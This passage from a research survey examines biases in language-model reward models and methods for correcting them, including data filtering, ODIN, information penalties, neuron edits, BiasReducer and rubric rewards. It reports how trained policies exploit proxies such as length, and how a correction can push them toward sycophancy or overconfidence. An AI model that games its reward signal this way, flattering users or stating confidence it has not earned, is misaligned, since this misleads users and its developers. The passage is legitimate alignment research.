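Preference data also can't show which biases a reward model has. Christian and colleagues' Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models still had different preferences after training on the same pairs. Analyzing those pairs would have produced the same hypotheses for both models, so it could not have predicted the difference. A reward model may also fail to learn a pattern in the labels, especially if the pattern is weak or hard to detect.

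The final test must therefore use counterfactual pairs scored by the reward model itself. For sustainability, the pairs should include prompts where the topic is relevant, such as a request for advice on reducing household waste. A lower score for mentioning sustainability in these answers would be evidence of a bias, whereas one in an unrelated answer might only reflect the annotators' reasonable preference for staying on topic.

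## Do corrections remove a bias or redirect it?

Correcting a bias also tests an explanation of where it came from. If a preference for bold text comes entirely from a few hundred mislabelled pairs, deleting those pairs should remove the preference without changing the reward model's other judgements. If the preference survives, or the model's accuracy also falls, the explanation was incomplete. Fine-tuning on counterfactual pairs had mixed results on this kind of test, clearly improving agreement with people on jargon and vagueness but not on structure or sycophancy.

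### Changing the data

In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) created a bias with a known source. They took 71,600 preference pairs and added a small number in which formatting alone decided the label. Pairs that falsely favoured bold text made up 0.7% of the training data, and pairs that falsely favoured lists made up 1.4%. The resulting reward model preferred the bold version of a response 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5%. When the researchers removed the format-biased pairs and retrained the model, these figures fell to 49.0% and 52.5%, close to the ideal 50%.

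About 2% of the data had therefore produced nearly all of the bias. But accuracy also fell by 3.7 to 7.6 points on the four parts of RewardBench. Li and colleagues conclude that simple filtering makes a reward model learn less about quality. The drop is puzzling if they removed only the planted pairs, which contained almost no information about quality. The filter may also have removed some genuine pairs, or the two training runs may have differed by chance.

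A natural preference for length is harder to remove. *Reward Bias Substitution* collects results from policies trained after researchers balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected responses. Singhal and colleagues' policy won 57% of simulated comparisons with an ordinary PPO policy on technical questions from Stack, but only 44% on RLCD. In a test by Bu and colleagues, the balanced policy won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%. Its answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning, so the correction had overshot by a wide margin. Long answers often win because they contain more, and balancing the data discards some of that information along with the bias.

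### Separate scores for length and quality

ODIN, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues published in 2024, changes the training loss instead. The reward model has two outputs, or heads. The loss trains one head to track length, penalizes the other for correlating with length, and fits their sum to the raters' choices. Suppose raters chose a long answer that scores 2.0 for quality and 1.5 for length over a short one that scores 2.4 and 0.6. The totals, 3.5 and 3.0, match that choice. After training, developers discard the length head, so the short answer scores higher, 2.4 to 2.0.

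In the original experiments, the quality head's correlation with length fell almost to zero, and policies trained against it outscored ordinary ones at the same response length. In Bu and colleagues' re-implementation, however, the resulting policy won 28% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 31%, though its answers were also shorter (206 tokens against 261).

Bu and colleagues' own variant keeps the length head and learns from each prompt how much weight to give it. The resulting policy won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, with answers averaging 228 tokens. If length were never relevant to quality, restoring the length head should not have helped. The result comes from a single run, but it fits the idea that some prompts need longer answers.

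### Penalising information about an attribute

A reward model's scores can have zero correlation with length and still depend on it, for example by penalising very short and very long answers equally. Li and colleagues' method, DIR, therefore penalises mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, whatever the shape of the relationship. DIR targets an attribute that the developer names, whereas InfoRM, one of the methods that failed to discard the keyword "AI" in Hahm and colleagues' experiments, compresses the reward model's internal state in general.

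For length, a small classifier looks at the difference between the reward model's internal states for the two responses and guesses whether the chosen one is longer. If q is the probability that the classifier gives to a label, the penalty is:

average over pairs of [log q(the pair's own label) − average of log q(each label in the batch)]

Suppose half the chosen responses in a batch are longer and half are shorter. If the classifier gives the right label a probability of 90%, the penalty is log 0.9 − (log 0.9 + log 0.1)/2, or 1.10. If it gives each label a probability of 50%, the penalty is 0. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model so that its internal states contain less information about the label.

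The penalty reduced the length preference only slightly. On RM-Bench, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.533 to 0.468. The original correlation is hard to attribute to raters choosing longer answers more often, because chosen responses in the training data were shorter on average than rejected ones (623 tokens against 707).

Policies trained with PPO nonetheless improved. A Llama policy averaged 66.2% across nine benchmarks, compared with 63.3% after training against a public Skywork reward model and 61.4% with a simple length penalty. A second policy scored 59.3%, 56.9% and 56.5%, in the same order. So much of the length preference remained that reducing it probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. The penalty used in training the reward model may have changed other things it learned.

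For sycophancy, Li and colleagues tested only the reward model. They added "Yes, you are right." to responses in 80% of the training data, placing it in the chosen response 70% of the time. They then added the phrase to the worse response in each test pair. An ordinary reward model preferred the better response 79.7% of the time, and the corrected one did so 86.2% of the time.

### Changing the score afterwards

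A length penalty needs no retraining. Shinoda and colleagues subtracted 0.001 points per character, so 1,000 extra characters cost a response one point. They also tried an existing method that fits a smooth curve to rewards at different lengths and subtracts it. These are the results for FsfairX on RM-Bench, whose hard comparisons have a plainer correct response:

| Correction | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
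| None | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| Subtracted curve | 59.6% | 80.1% |
| Neuron intervention | 89.0% | 49.0% |

The subtracted curve replaced one bias with its opposite.

Shinoda and colleagues developed the neuron intervention themselves. They recorded each neuron's activation at the end of 500 examples and found the neurons whose activations rose or fell most consistently with length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text. When the reward model scores a new response, the method replaces these neurons' activations with their median values. It changes fewer than 2% of the neurons, mostly in early layers.

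In one example, FsfairX scored a well-formatted but false explanation of autumn leaves at −3.03 and a plain, correct one at −3.05. After the intervention, the false explanation scored −3.13 and the correct one −3.06. Across RM-Bench, though, the method avoided the usual trade-off largely because it changed very little. A second reward model, GRM, gained 1.9 points on hard comparisons and lost 0.5 on easy ones. The method selects neurons by correlation, so it can miss neurons that cause higher rewards, and other neurons may carry the same information as the selected ones.

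Shinoda and colleagues also used the edited reward models to label data for DPO. With FsfairX, a Llama policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.8% to 39.5%, but its answers shortened only from 2,368 to 2,345 characters. The simple length penalty raised the adjusted win rate to 44.0% and cut answers to 1,881 characters, but the unadjusted win rate fell from 49.7% to 46.9%.

### Why might a correction affect other attributes?

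According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, suppressing one unwanted attribute can shift optimisation towards others correlated with it. Tests on a fixed set of responses miss this, because the effect depends on which responses the policy produces.

The researchers' simplest example has a reward equal to length + confidence + quality, where only quality matters. The developer removes length from the reward. If the three features are normally distributed among the base policy's responses, each with a standard deviation of 1, the correction changes the optimal policy's averages as follows, where β is the optimisation strength (the paper uses β for the inverse quantity, so its own formulas divide by β):

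change in confidence = −β × correlation between length and confidence

change in quality = −β × correlation between length and quality

Rewarding length also promotes whatever accompanies it, and that stops when the reward for length goes. The table shows four base policies at β = 1:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | The paper's label |
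|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model and the correction are the same in all four rows, so any test on the same fixed responses gives the same result for each, even if the tester knows every response's true quality. Comparing the policies trained before and after the correction distinguishes the four cases if the tester measures quality and the other unwanted attributes. A developer could also predict the outcome by reweighting a large enough sample of the base policy's own responses, as in Theorem 1.

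"Substitution" is a misleading name for the third row, because confidence, which is an unwanted attribute here, falls rather than replacing length. The paper's definition counts any change in another unwanted attribute, up or down. Confidence would rise only if it were more common in shorter answers. With a correlation of −0.5, removing the reward for length would raise average confidence by 0.5.

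Such correlations exist in real responses. The researchers examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's conduct were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore encourage flattery. Similarly, Shapira and colleagues' minimal penalty on sycophancy would also shift any attribute that is more common in agreeing responses.

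### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To look for substitution in training, the researchers optimised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Llama-8B. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. Each penalty had four training runs of 600 steps. These are the averages:

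| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Free-form accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Right answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

With the larger penalty, free-form accuracy fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by 4. Confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the penalty worked.

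The harm is clear, but the evidence that optimisation moved from length to confidence is weaker. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but about four-fifths of that growth came from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence. Shorter answers may have left out reasoning the policy needed, which would be overcorrection. The study did not test whether the reward favoured confidence more strongly among the trained policy's responses, and it did not measure refusals.

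The size of the penalty matters too. Training without a penalty lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, partly because the researchers capped them at 256. The smaller penalty roughly cancelled that increase, and none of its effects on confidence or accuracy clearly differed from chance. Only the larger penalty did clear damage, and it made responses shorter than they had been before training. Four runs per setting may have been too few to detect a smaller effect.

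Sycophancy did not change significantly, despite its link with shorter answers. However, this test measured whether the policy abandoned correct answers when challenged, not whether it endorsed someone's bad behaviour.

### Passing one test and failing another

The researchers also re-tested two published corrections on the five reward models from Fein and colleagues' audit: the subtracted curve that Shinoda and colleagues tried, and the linear projection from the audit. Each reward model chose among 64 responses per prompt.

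Subtracting the fitted curve reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts together. Among responses to the same prompt, which are the only ones best-of-N compares, the average size rose from 0.103 to 0.116. This can happen because some prompts get both long answers and high scores. A curve fitted to all prompts includes that pattern as if it were length bias, so subtracting the curve penalises length within each prompt, where the reward model may have had little preference.

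The effect on the selected responses was small and uneven. After adjustment for length, the new selections beat the original ones for two reward models, lost for two and tied for one. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on school maths fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The linear projection did better, winning for every model except AllenAI-Llama-8B, which won 46.2% of its comparisons. These tests show that a correction can pass a check and still fail, but they can't show whether the corrections replaced one bias with another, because they measured no other unwanted attribute.

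The same paper surveys 30 earlier studies of corrections. Five had at least one result in which a measure of quality fell, though in two of those the fall appeared only in the re-tests. Twelve others reported better policies but didn't measure enough other attributes to rule out substitution, and the remaining 13 didn't isolate the correction's effect on a policy's quality. The survey shows that few researchers looked for substitution, but not that the corrections caused it.

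CROME, by Srivastava and colleagues, is one of the better-documented successes. It trains a reward model on rewritten responses, and it raised a policy's length-adjusted win rate from 52.4% to 59.9% with slightly shorter answers. In best-of-N sampling, refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. On the attributes measured, this is close to removing bias without redirecting it, but the study did not measure confidence or sycophancy.

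### Choosing corrections for each dataset

BiasReducer, which Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, corrects several attributes at once. It edits only the weights w that turn a reward model's final activations into a score. For each attribute, the researchers find the direction C in which activations vary with that attribute, then reduce the weights along it:

new w = w − λ × (w · C / C · C) × C

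At λ = 1, the score no longer depends on activations along C. The researchers choose λ separately for each attribute to change rewards as much as possible while keeping the loss of accuracy within a fixed limit. For a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy by how strongly the reward varies with them and how much each edit would change the scores. This ranking doesn't require data on which responses people prefer.

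Applying several edits raised average accuracy across five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, and from 32.8% to 50.8% on comparisons where people had chosen the shorter, plainer answer. Reward models that penalise elaborate answers score higher on both tests, so overcorrection would also raise the scores. On JudgeBiasBench, which covers a wider range of biases, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 73.9%.

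The policy tests are more useful here. Liu and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO against RM-Mistral-7B, before and after editing it. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the responses:

| Policy and reward | Quality, out of 10 | Verbosity score | Sycophancy score | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen, original reward | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen, edited reward | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
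| Llama, before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama, original reward | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama, edited reward | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Verbosity and sycophancy both fell without a loss of quality. If suppressing verbosity had pushed these policies towards flattery, sycophancy should have risen. But BiasReducer could also correct sycophancy, and the study did not report the policies' confidence or factual accuracy, which the length penalty had worsened.

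### Rewards built from written rubrics

A rubric makes some of these side effects easier to see, because each behaviour has its own weight. Gaebler and colleagues turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. Three language models each scored responses on the criteria and also ranked the responses, using the constitution as a guide. The researchers then fitted weights that predicted each model's rankings from its scores.

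Gemma's rankings favoured sycophancy even though the constitution discourages it. The rubric made this preference visible as a single number, the fitted weight on sycophancy, which was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

Gaebler and colleagues corrected the bias mainly by adding a penalty. They asked models to rate the same text twice, once after the user had said they liked it and once after they had said they disliked it. Larger penalties substantially narrowed the difference between the two ratings in all three models. The improvement extended from the poems and maths solutions used in training to arguments, though some difference remained. Refitting the weights so that undesirable behaviours could not receive a positive weight gave similar results.

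A rubric can also keep out a bias that its criteria cannot express. In one experiment, researchers changed preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. As the share of altered labels grew, policies trained with ordinary neural reward models became more stereotyped, even when recommending films. Policies trained with rubric rewards changed little. The rubric could record that a model treated men and women differently, but not which group benefited, so no weight on that criterion could reward the stereotype directly.

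These policies learned by imitating the highest-scoring response in a fixed set. Reinforcement learning would let a policy search for new ways to raise its score, and Gaebler and colleagues warn that these could include behaviours the rubric doesn't cover.

### Comparing what the studies measured

| Correction | Tested on a policy? | Other unwanted attributes measured in the policy |
|---|---|---|
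| Deleting format-biased pairs | No | None |
| ODIN | Yes, with reinforcement learning | None |
| Information penalty on length | Yes, with PPO and DPO | None |
| Information penalty on sycophancy or format | No | None |
| Neuron intervention | Yes, with DPO | None beyond length, which was a target |
| Subtracted curve and linear projection, as re-tested | Best-of-N only | None |
| Length penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution* | Yes, with GRPO | Confidence and sycophancy |
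| BiasReducer | Yes, with best-of-N and GRPO | Sycophancy, which could also be a target |
| Rubric penalty on sycophancy | Yes, by imitating selected responses | No full set of other unwanted attributes |

The two GRPO studies seem to disagree, but they corrected length by different amounts. BiasReducer left Qwen's answers 4% longer than before training and Llama's 3% shorter, while the larger length penalty left answers 11% shorter. A direct comparison would apply both corrections to the same policy, adjust them until the answers were equally long, and measure factual accuracy, confidence and sycophancy. If only the length penalty reduced accuracy, the cause would be the way it corrects length. If both corrections reduced accuracy, the cause would more likely be the shorter answers.
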